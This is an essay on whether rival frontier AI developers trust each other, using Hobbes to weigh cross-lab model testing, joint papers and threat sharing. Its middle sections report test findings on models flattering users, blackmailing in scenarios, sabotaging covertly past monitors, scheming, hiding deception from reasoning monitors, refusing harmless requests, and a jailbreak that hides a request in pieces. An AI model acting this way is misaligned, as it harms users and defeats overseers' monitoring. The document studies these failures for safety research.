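# Observed cooperation and restraint among rival frontier AI developers

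## What a war of all against all would look like among AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a handful of companies do so, and they compete for the same customers, engineers and computing power. They have also tested each other's models, passed on warnings about attackers and held back products they could have sold. Restraint means forgoing something that would bring a competitive gain, such as releasing a finished model or starting a training run. Political philosophers have long asked whether rivals can trust each other to hold back when no authority can make them. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known answer, which is that without a common power over them, people live in a war of all against all, in which each must expect attack from every other and acts accordingly.

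Three American companies lead the field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google develops Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, have smaller market shares, and Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lead in revenue can change quickly. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion, almost three times as much as Anthropic, according to an Economist article relayed by Minval Politika in *Битва ИИ-гигантов* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to Pejic (2026) in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. These two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners and OpenAI leaves out the partners' share. OpenAI has since used discounts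 to win business customers from Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. The companies also compete for talent, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*.

The leading developers' best models are very close in capability. In late November 2026, the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic tied at about 174 on the aggregate capability index published by Epoch AI, a research institute, according to Parekh. On other tests, the leader varies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting and ties with its rivals one setting lower. *Evaluating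 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law. No developer keeps the lead for long. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a ten-day period, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

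A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. It then applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI both writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has met them, so a framework of this kind is a company's promise about its own future conduct.

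### Hobbes on war

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people are close enough in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Because they are nearly equal, they have equal hope of getting what they want, and when two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies. AI developers whose leads last about three months are nearly equal in this sense, since several of them can reasonably hope to be first.

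Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be stealing a rival's model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Winning a rival's customers with a better or cheaper product would not count as an attack, even if it badly hurt the rival.

Diffidence, Hobbes's word for distrust, makes people attack for safety. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable defence against neighbours one cannot trust is to master them first. Even people who would be content with modest bounds have to expand, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and a purely defensive party could not hold out against them for long. A developer that would rather go slowly is in a similar position if it expects its rivals to go fast. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more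 capable successors with little or no human work. The pressure would be greatest there, because a developer that achieved it first might turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody could close.

Glory makes people fight over reputation, down to "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Among AI developers, the closest equivalent is competition over rankings. PYMNTS notes in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis index. Mowshowitz remarks that the charts in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 launch were, as usual, somewhat selected to make the model look good.

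Hobbes defines war as a known disposition to fight, whether or not any fighting occurs. It lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary". He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days, not a shower or two. A year without fighting between two developers would therefore not prove that they were at peace.

Precautions are also poor evidence. Hobbes points out that people lock their doors and chests even where laws and armed officers protect them. He takes this as a sign of what they think of their neighbours, but these people live at peace under a government. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. This shows that OpenAI expects copying, but very little about whether its rivals can trust one another in anything else.

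A war of all against all among AI developers would look more like Hobbes's account of kings than his account of individuals in the state of nature. With no power above them, kings keep forts, guns and spies trained on one another, while their subjects go on working and prospering. AI developers would likewise be rich and busy, but none would stake anything important on another's word. Hobbes writes that when individuals cannot be sure of keeping what they make, there is no industry, trade or building, and life is short. Investors do not hand over large sums in such conditions, yet Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market listing in November 2026, by Pejic's figures.

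### Why the first to keep a promise is exposed

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explains why such parties cannot escape conflict simply by making promises. He argues that it is rational for everyone to seek peace where there is hope of it. Everyone should therefore be willing to give up the right to do whatever they like, but only if others do too, because anyone who gives it up alone becomes prey.

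When two parties make a covenant that both are to perform later, one of them has to go first. That party has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without the fear of some coercive power. By performing first, it "does but betray himself to his enemy". In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the covenant void. If a power over both parties can compel performance, the fear that the other won't perform is no longer reasonable, so whoever is due to go first is obliged to do so.

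Hobbes adds that the suspicion must come from something that happened after the promise, such as a new fact or sign of bad faith. A party cannot break a promise because of a doubt it already had when it made the promise. This matters for any developer that makes a pledge knowing that its rivals are racing and then cites the race as its reason for dropping the pledge.

### A loose claim and a strict one

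In its looser sense, the claim that AI developers are in a Hobbesian war means that rivals never cooperate. One joint project is enough to refute this, such as the 2025 cross-evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models with permission.

The strict claim is that no rival can rely on another without an enforcer. This is much closer to what Hobbes held, and cooperation alone does not refute it, because he expected people at war to cooperate. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes argues that nobody can survive a state of war alone, so everyone needs allies. A known cheat can find them only through other people's mistakes, which it would be foolish to count on.

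Hobbes denies that such alliances bring lasting security. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he argues that a small band is never safe, because a few more people on the other side can be enough to defeat it. He adds that allies who have beaten a common enemy go back to fighting each other once their interests differ.

Hobbes's answer to the fool exposes a weakness in the strict claim, because he accepts that once one party has performed, the other has good reason to perform too, even if no power compels it. A firm that knows its rival will want partners again next year therefore has some reason to go first. Hobbes would probably respond, as he argues in chapter 14, that people's passions lead them to break covenants, and that pride in keeping one's word is too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth. That is a strong argument against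 trusting companies, but it applies less clearly to a few large firms that deal with one another year after year and watch each other closely.

The strict claim can therefore be tested against how developers behave. It would count against the claim if developers repeatedly made the first move toward restraint or cooperation, at a real sacrifice and without being compelled, and their rivals repeatedly did the same. The claim would hold up if such promises lapsed at the first suspicion or were never acted on.

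### Five questions for each case

Hobbes's own reasoning supplies the questions that separate those outcomes.

1. Was it costly? Hobbes lists forbearing an action among the signs from which others can infer a party's will. But holding back reveals something only if the action was worth taking. A costly signal is an act that a party would not take if its stated intention were false, because the act loses it money, time or position. The training runs that OpenAI delayed in 2026 are better candidates than any statement of principles.

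2. Could outsiders check it? Nobody is a fit arbitrator in their own cause, Hobbes argues, and neither is anyone who stands to profit from one side's victory. When two parties dispute a fact, they have to credit a third. A developer's own report that it has kept its promise does not meet that standard. An assessor who depends on the developer for the next contract may not meet it either.

3. Did rivals reciprocate? The duty to lay down a right applies only when others lay theirs down too. A firm that holds back and gets nothing in return has made what Hobbes calls a free gift, perhaps in hope of friendship or a good name. A gift can start something, and he thinks the receiver owes enough gratitude that the giver has no cause to regret it. Until a rival responds, though, the gift is evidence about one firm only.

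4. Was it free of legal compulsion? A firm that waits because a regulator ordered it to wait has shown that the regulator is strong, and nothing about trust. All these companies live under states and courts that enforce contracts and punish theft, so their record is not a pure test of anarchy. An American developer and a Chinese one come nearer to it, since they answer to different governments.

5. Did it serve all, or only a group against an outsider? Two leaders who combine against a third firm are doing what Hobbes predicts. The strict claim comes under pressure only when cooperation extends to rivals who have no common enemy, or outlasts the enemy they had.

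Suppose Firm A and Firm B each promise to delay their next model by three months for further safety tests, and the press reports a truce. The firms could have made these promises under very different circumstances.

| Question | Only an announcement | Evidence of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Neither model would have been ready sooner | Both models are finished and customers are waiting |
| Outside check | Each firm reports on itself | An assessor with no stake in either firm confirms that both models are ready and unreleased |
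| Reciprocity | B releases in week five | B waits the full three months, although it could take A's customers |
| Legal compulsion | The law requires ninety days of testing | No law or regulator requires a delay |
| Who is covered | Both promises lapse once Firm C catches up | Firm C can join on the same terms |

A firm that holds back a finished model for three months may give up its entire time in the lead, because no model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's index for much longer than that. If B releases in week five of A's delay, A has suffered what chapter 14 warns of. Waiting still hurt A, and an assessor may have confirmed the delay, but the delay shows only that A was willing to take the risk.

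Even if every entry in the right-hand column holds, each firm may have delayed only to fix faults in its own model, without relying on the other to wait. The timing would help to show whether this was the case. If A had fixed its faults by week six but still waited until week twelve, knowing that B could release at any time, concern for the quality of its own product would not explain the last six weeks.

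## Joint safety research and tests of each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in June and early July 2025, and both then published their findings. No law required them to do this. Such tests had little precedent, and OpenAI (2025) called this the first major cross-evaluation between laboratories. It is a good first case for the strict claim because both companies took part on equal terms and their accounts are detailed.

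### How the 2025 exercise worked

The two companies tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic looked for the most worrying things a model might try if it had the chance, but did not try to estimate how often such chances arise in real use or whether the attempts would succeed.

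Each company tested the other's models through an API, the public interface that outside programmers use to build products on a model. Anthropic therefore tested OpenAI's models rather than ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and filters. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models because they would have interrupted the tests. Otherwise, the testers had roughly the same access as any paying customer.

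Each company picked tests from its own internal collection and ran them with few changes. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings, and released parallel reports on 27 August 2025.

This arrangement required much less trust than the covenants Hobbes worried about, because neither side had to go first. Both companies tested during the same weeks and published on the same day, so neither was vulnerable to the other for long. Until publication, each also held unflattering results about the other, which probably gave both a reason to be fair.

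Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that earlier in August Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Hobbes allows a party to abandon a covenant when a new sign of bad faith appears, and Anthropic arguably had one. Both companies still published their findings. However, the testing was already over when Anthropic imposed the ban, so the dispute put only the publication at risk.

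### What Anthropic found

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For comparison, Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's researchers put most of their work into an automated auditor, starting from 250 seed prompts that each described a situation to explore. A variant of Claude Opus 4 without the usual safety refusals played the user and invented details such as a company's files or the output of a software tool. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 acted as judge and scored the conversations on traits such as flattery or willingness to help with harm. The judge did not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model named itself. The reported misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations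 of 32 turns and another 250 conversations of 80 turns. The researchers also read samples themselves.

The scores are not meaningful in absolute terms because they depend on what the 250 prompts happened to test. Bowman and colleagues treat only clear differences between models as informative.

Overall, Anthropic's researchers judged o3 to be as well aligned as their own models, or better. They said the same of o4-mini in their summary, but in their detailed results it scored close to the weaker OpenAI models on many measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with clearly harmful requests, including requests to help plan attacks. In a milder example, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 to rearrange the savings of a 68-year-old widow who worried about market swings. GPT-4.1 proposed a risky portfolio that would have raised the firm's annual fees from about 1% to around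 3%. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

o3 was cautious, but it also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations. Sonnet 4 did so in under 1%.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed with and praised users too much. In the worst cases, a model first suggested that the user seek help, then came to endorse what looked like the user's delusions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most.

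Anthropic also used two sets of purpose-built scenarios. In the first, Agentic Misalignment, a model works inside a fictional organisation where it could choose to do harm, for example by blackmailing someone. Anthropic had to alter these scenarios to run them on the reasoning models, so the results are not comparable with those for the other models. In the altered version, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

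The second set, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a harmless task and a secret harmful one, while another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. The Claude models succeeded at covert sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to general ability, because their setup discarded the reasoning that OpenAI's models produced between turns, which may have handicapped them.

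A separate automated investigator, which chose its own lines of questioning, ran 50 times on each model. It found OpenAI's models somewhat easier to misuse, and this time o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making OpenAI look worse, so its findings deserve most weight where they go against that interest, as in the overall verdict on o3 and the criticism of Claude Opus 4. Its finding about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 does serve Anthropic's interest, but OpenAI accepted that the misuse results broadly matched problems it was already working on. A remaining weakness is that the judge was a Claude model, which may score text written in its own style higher even when the names are hidden.

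### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared the results with those from four of its own models.

The first area was the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among a developer's built-in rules, the instructions of the business using the model, and the requests of the person typing. In one test, OpenAI put a password in the model's hidden instructions and tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models. They also did better than o3 at following their instructions when a user pushed against them over several turns. That lead is less impressive because OpenAI's testers had written those conversations to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to Claude.

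OpenAI next tested how well the models resisted jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer prohibits. It tried 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations each, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automated grader scored each answer for badness. OpenAI reported the average of one minus badness for the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so a higher figure means a more robust model.

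The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the grader, which sometimes marked a tactful refusal as compliance. OpenAI corrected the scores in its rival's favour when it could have published them without comment.

In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving away answers. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did extremely well, far better than Opus 4 with reasoning. OpenAI's API has a separate channel for developer instructions. Using it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, but OpenAI left those scores out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent channel.

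The two companies' models behaved very differently in tests of hallucination, or confident false statements. OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but also gave few correct answers. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also more false ones. GPT-4o did best on these questions.

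OpenAI also used SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions. On music, Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 81%. When they did answer, o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. OpenAI credited Claude with recognising its own uncertainty but argued that so many refusals limit its usefulness. Someone who needs reliable answers more than frequent ones could prefer the Claude models on the same figures.

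The last area was scheming, which covers lying, deliberately underperforming and meeting a goal by illegitimate means. OpenAI designed 13 simulated workplaces to test for it with Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception. In one, a supervisor grants access to a powerful tool only if the model promises not to use it, and the model later finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. In another, the model receives an impossible programming task and may falsely report success.

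OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the rates of scheming. It found almost no difference between the two developers' models. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly. In some runs, a model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes the results harder to interpret, since a model may behave better when it detects a test.

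### Limits of the exercise

Each company tested only models the other had already released. Bowman and colleagues judged further nasty surprises unlikely, partly because the public had been using all six models for some time. Testing only released models also meant the exercise could not keep a dangerous model off the market. The exercise left out some of the best models of the day. Anthropic skipped o3-pro because the interface that model needed did not work well with Anthropic's tools, and GPT-5 was not yet available.

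The two companies also had unequal access to each other's models' reasoning. Anthropic could not use any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI quoted passages of Opus 4's reasoning in its report. Anthropic also ran most of its tests of OpenAI's models in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with simulated tools in about 6% of conversations.

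Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and the way they chose tests supports that warning. Anthropic had built Agentic Misalignment around Claude's known faults, and OpenAI had developed nearly all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Such tests are good at finding faults the tester already knows from its own models, but they can easily miss faults that only the other company's model has. Neither company had to submit to tests that an outsider had chosen.

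The tests were run on models from 2025, which both companies have since replaced several times. Their results can't be used to judge how safe GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 is.

Publication carried some commercial risk, because it gave customers a competitor's account of each company's faults. VentureBeat presented the findings as useful to businesses deciding which model to buy. But both companies had already released newer models, which reduced the risk. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August and used its report to point out how much the new model had improved. Anthropic likewise reported that its newer Claude Opus 4.1 showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy.

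It is also unclear how much the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI treated most of Anthropic's findings as confirmation of work already under way, and it credited its progress on misuse partly to its own new training technique. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its models, but it did not attribute the improvements in Opus 4.1 to OpenAI's tests.

### The second round

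OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have come close to testing each other's models again. The Information first reported this in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the reported terms, described in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, a legally binding agreement would give each company API access to the other's commercial models, and each would promise not to keep the data it obtained. The agreement excluded models that had not yet gone on sale, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the same story.

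The deal had most likely lapsed before the public heard of it, though accounts differ. Rai describes negotiations as still in progress on 22 September. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan writes for an investment site and took this from a podcast's summary of the coverage, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits with The Information's headline, which is in the past tense, and with 华尔街见闻, which places the talks earlier in the year.

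Neither company appears to have published results from a second round by December 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in mid-September that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Making such an announcement is much easier than agreeing to let a rival test one's models.

In the same month, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let their competitors test each model before its release. He conceded that the other laboratories had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

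| | 2025 exercise | 2026 draft agreement | Musk's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies |
| Models | Already on sale | Already on sale | Not yet released |
| Access | API, with some external filters relaxed | API, with a promise to keep no data | Competitors run their own test systems |
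| Outcome | Both companies published results | Reportedly abandoned | No agreement from rivals as of mid-September 2026 |

Musk's version would fix the most serious defect of the 2025 exercise, because a warning before release could still change what a company does. It would also address Ehsan's point about narrower deals, that two dominant companies certifying each other could put smaller competitors at a disadvantage without making anyone much safer. An arrangement that included Chinese developers would be difficult to dismiss as an alliance of leaders against outsiders. But it would also be the hardest to enforce, since no single government has authority over all the members.

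Much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). OpenAI has given wider access to independent evaluators rather than competitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will see some unreleased OpenAI models, which is more access than Anthropic got in 2025.

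### Shared papers and published tools

Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. The best-known example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. The paper argues that reading this text is a useful way to catch a model planning something harmful, but that developers could easily lose this opportunity. Changes in training might produce models whose written reasoning no longer reveals what they are about to do.

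In the 2025 cross-evaluation, OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, which makes its deception fairly easy to monitor. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while it was deceiving someone, so a monitor that worked well on o3 might miss a lot of deception by Opus 4.

The paper is only modest evidence of cooperation, though. Individual researchers signed it, and their employers took on no obligation. The researchers asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitoring. A company would show restraint only if it gave up a profitable training method because of its effect on monitoring, and the signatures cannot show that any company did so.

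*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper with authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks and found that most of them failed. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped write Anthropic's report on the cross-evaluation, and Kai Xiao of OpenAI, whom Anthropic had thanked for his help with the exercise, were both authors. Working relationships between individual researchers seem to have outlasted the joint project, though their employers did not repeat it.

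A developer can also release its tests for others to use. At the time of the exercise, Anthropic was releasing SHADE-Arena, the materials for Agentic Misalignment and its automated auditing agent. Bowman and colleagues consider this more promising than joint exercises, which they expected to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. Coordinating with another company takes a lot of effort, and the testers have to work with unfamiliar models. A published test requires no negotiation, and smaller developers and outside researchers can use it on the same terms as OpenAI.

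A released test is what Hobbes would call a free gift, so it matters whether rivals use it. The 2025 reports do not show that OpenAI used the released tests. Anthropic itself ran SHADE-Arena and Agentic Misalignment on OpenAI's models. OpenAI praised Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as those for whistleblowing, because they covered situations outside its normal testing, but it did not commit to using them again.

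SimpleQA, the set of factual questions in OpenAI's half of the exercise, is a clearer case of adoption by a rival. OpenAI released it in 2024. In September 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published SimpleQA Verified, a publicly available set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original, with mistakes corrected and duplicates removed. Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's score on the new version when it launched the model in November 2025.

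This is real reciprocity, but in an area where cooperation is easy. OpenAI regards factual accuracy as part of safety, but customers also pay for it, so Google had a commercial reason to measure it anyway. If a rival adopted a test that made its product look worse or delayed a launch, that would be much stronger evidence.

### Is sharing safety work cheap?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still side with Hobbes. They could argue that safety research earns little money, that a competitor can't use a list of blackmail scenarios to build a better product, and that a company that shares such research looks responsible and gives up almost nothing. If rivals cooperate only when little is at stake, their cooperation doesn't refute the strict claim.

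This is mostly true of papers and published tests. A released test shows what a developer worries about but very little about how it trains its models. Releasing one can even benefit the developer, because if the test becomes the industry standard, the developer will have had the most practice at passing it.

Ehsan gives three reasons why a company might refuse to let a rival test its model. The tester learns where the model is strong and where its safeguards fail, and a direct competitor is best placed to exploit this. The tester also collects the model's answers, which it could use to train its own model through distillation. Finally, testing could add to the company's legal liability. If a rival warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, anyone harmed later can produce the warning in court. Musk also said the liability in such a case would be enormous.

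The first two costs were small in 2025, since OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models that any customer could already query. Relaxing the filters gave away a little more. Anthropic reported a substantial logistical investment, while OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, so the burden on staff is open to dispute. The sceptic is therefore right that the 2025 exercise was not a very costly signal. The main drawback for both companies was embarrassment, which they limited by publishing after they had launched newer models.

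The drawbacks would be much greater if the models were unreleased. A competitor would learn about a product before its launch, and the company would receive a written warning while it could still act on it, though that timing would also make the warning valuable. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable, because the first company to accept it creates a legal record that its competitors avoid. He thinks a rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage, which is very close to Hobbes's argument for a common power.

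The terms of the 2026 draft suggest that the companies took such drawbacks seriously and thought the access had value. They brought in lawyers, left out unreleased models and planned to forbid each other from keeping data. The collapse of the deal does not prove that the drawbacks were too great, because companies also drop projects with few drawbacks when their staff are busy. Legal protection for good-faith warnings might lead the two companies to resume talks if liability was the obstacle, but it would change very little if they were afraid of showing a rival their best work.

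## Industry bodies and the exchange of threat information

Telling a rival about a flaw takes less trust than letting it search for one, because the sender decides what to reveal and gives the rival no special access to its models. Six large American companies have a standing arrangement to share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they support and govern.

### The Frontier Model Forum

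Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The Forum deals mainly with the most serious dangers, such as AI help with biological or chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

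The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives three conditions of membership. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute to the Forum. The board has six members, one from each member company, so existing members presumably decide whether an applicant's record is good enough.

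xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral are all outside. xAI clearly has the resources to meet the first condition, so either it has chosen to stay out or the other two conditions stand in its way.

The Forum is very small next to its members. Its operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3 million every 23 minutes. Administration took between 35% and 42% of the Forum's spending. The four founders and several philanthropic donors also support a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund. The Forum has managed the fund since the previous manager announced its own closure in June 2025. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

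### What members agreed to share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. In that year, they also helped Anthropic notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks it was publishing, and helped OpenAI notify them about its reports on malicious users. Both companies therefore passed on useful warnings before the agreement existed.

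The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on who the attackers are, how they got in, or technical traces that would help others recognise them.
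- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Any member may send such information to the others through the Forum. So far the companies have shared it only with each other. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

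Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including repairing a company's own systems, improving its tests and creating training data to close a known safety gap. None covers building a better product or advertising a rival's weaknesses. The Forum has also built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

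These limits would be hard to police. Training data that teaches a model to recognise dangerous chemistry might also make it better at chemistry, and only the recipient would know what it had done with the data. The agreement is also voluntary, and the Forum's public descriptions mention no deadline for sending a warning and no penalty for withholding one.

### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate scientist or someone planning an attack.

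In May, the Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements across its member firms, but it gave no examples. Neither document states how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or how quickly anyone acted on them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a jailbreak that still works would help attackers. But the Forum could publish three figures without revealing how any attack works: the number of warnings, the number of members that had sent at least one, and the median time to a fix. Readers could then largely tell whether members reciprocate.

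The May document also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continuously and voluntarily, often before anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a formal notice to a public authority after a particular event, usually required by law. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

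The Forum argues that sharing information should not automatically trigger a duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. This is plausible, especially for near misses. But it also suits the members, since it lets them decide which events are only early signs and therefore stay private. A clear legal definition of an incident would remove much of that discretion. The Forum recommends precise definitions, and says the companies that will have to report should help write them.

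### From a discovery to a rival's fix

Suppose a researcher at Firm A, a Forum member, gets the firm's model to give dangerous advice about a virus by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces and hiding them in a long document. This is a vulnerability, and if the advice is good enough to help someone make a weapon, it also reveals a capability of concern.

When a firm finds prompts that get past its filters, it first repairs the filters. It can then send the other members of its industry body the prompts, a description of the answers they produced and the repair it made. It should leave out its customers' names, its training methods and the date of its next launch, because nobody needs these to fix the flaw and sharing them could expose trade secrets or break competition law.

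On Wednesday, Firm B's safety team tries the prompts on its own model and finds that they work there too. The team writes training examples that teach the model to refuse, tightens the filter and adds the prompts to its pre-release tests. These are all permitted uses. By Friday the trick no longer works on either model.

A developer that warns a rival about a threat gives it free research and, for a few days, knowledge of a weakness in a competing product. In return, the developer can expect a similar warning one day, and it also benefits if the rival avoids a disaster that would damage every developer's reputation. A member of the Frontier Model Forum could accept warnings for years and send none. The other members would probably notice over time and could stop sending theirs, but outsiders would not notice because the Forum doesn't publish how many warnings are sent.

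Firm C does not belong to the Forum, so it receives no warning. An attacker who fails against A and B can try the same document on C's model. If C has released the model's weights, nobody can fix the copies already in circulation.

Anthropic's model Fable went off the market in June 2026 amid reports that Amazon, a fellow Forum member, had found a jailbreak in it. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that outsiders still did not know whether the flaw was severe or was a jailbreak at all. They also did not know whether the Trump administration had acted out of concern for national security or disdain for Anthropic. Transformer does not connect Amazon's finding with the Forum's channel.

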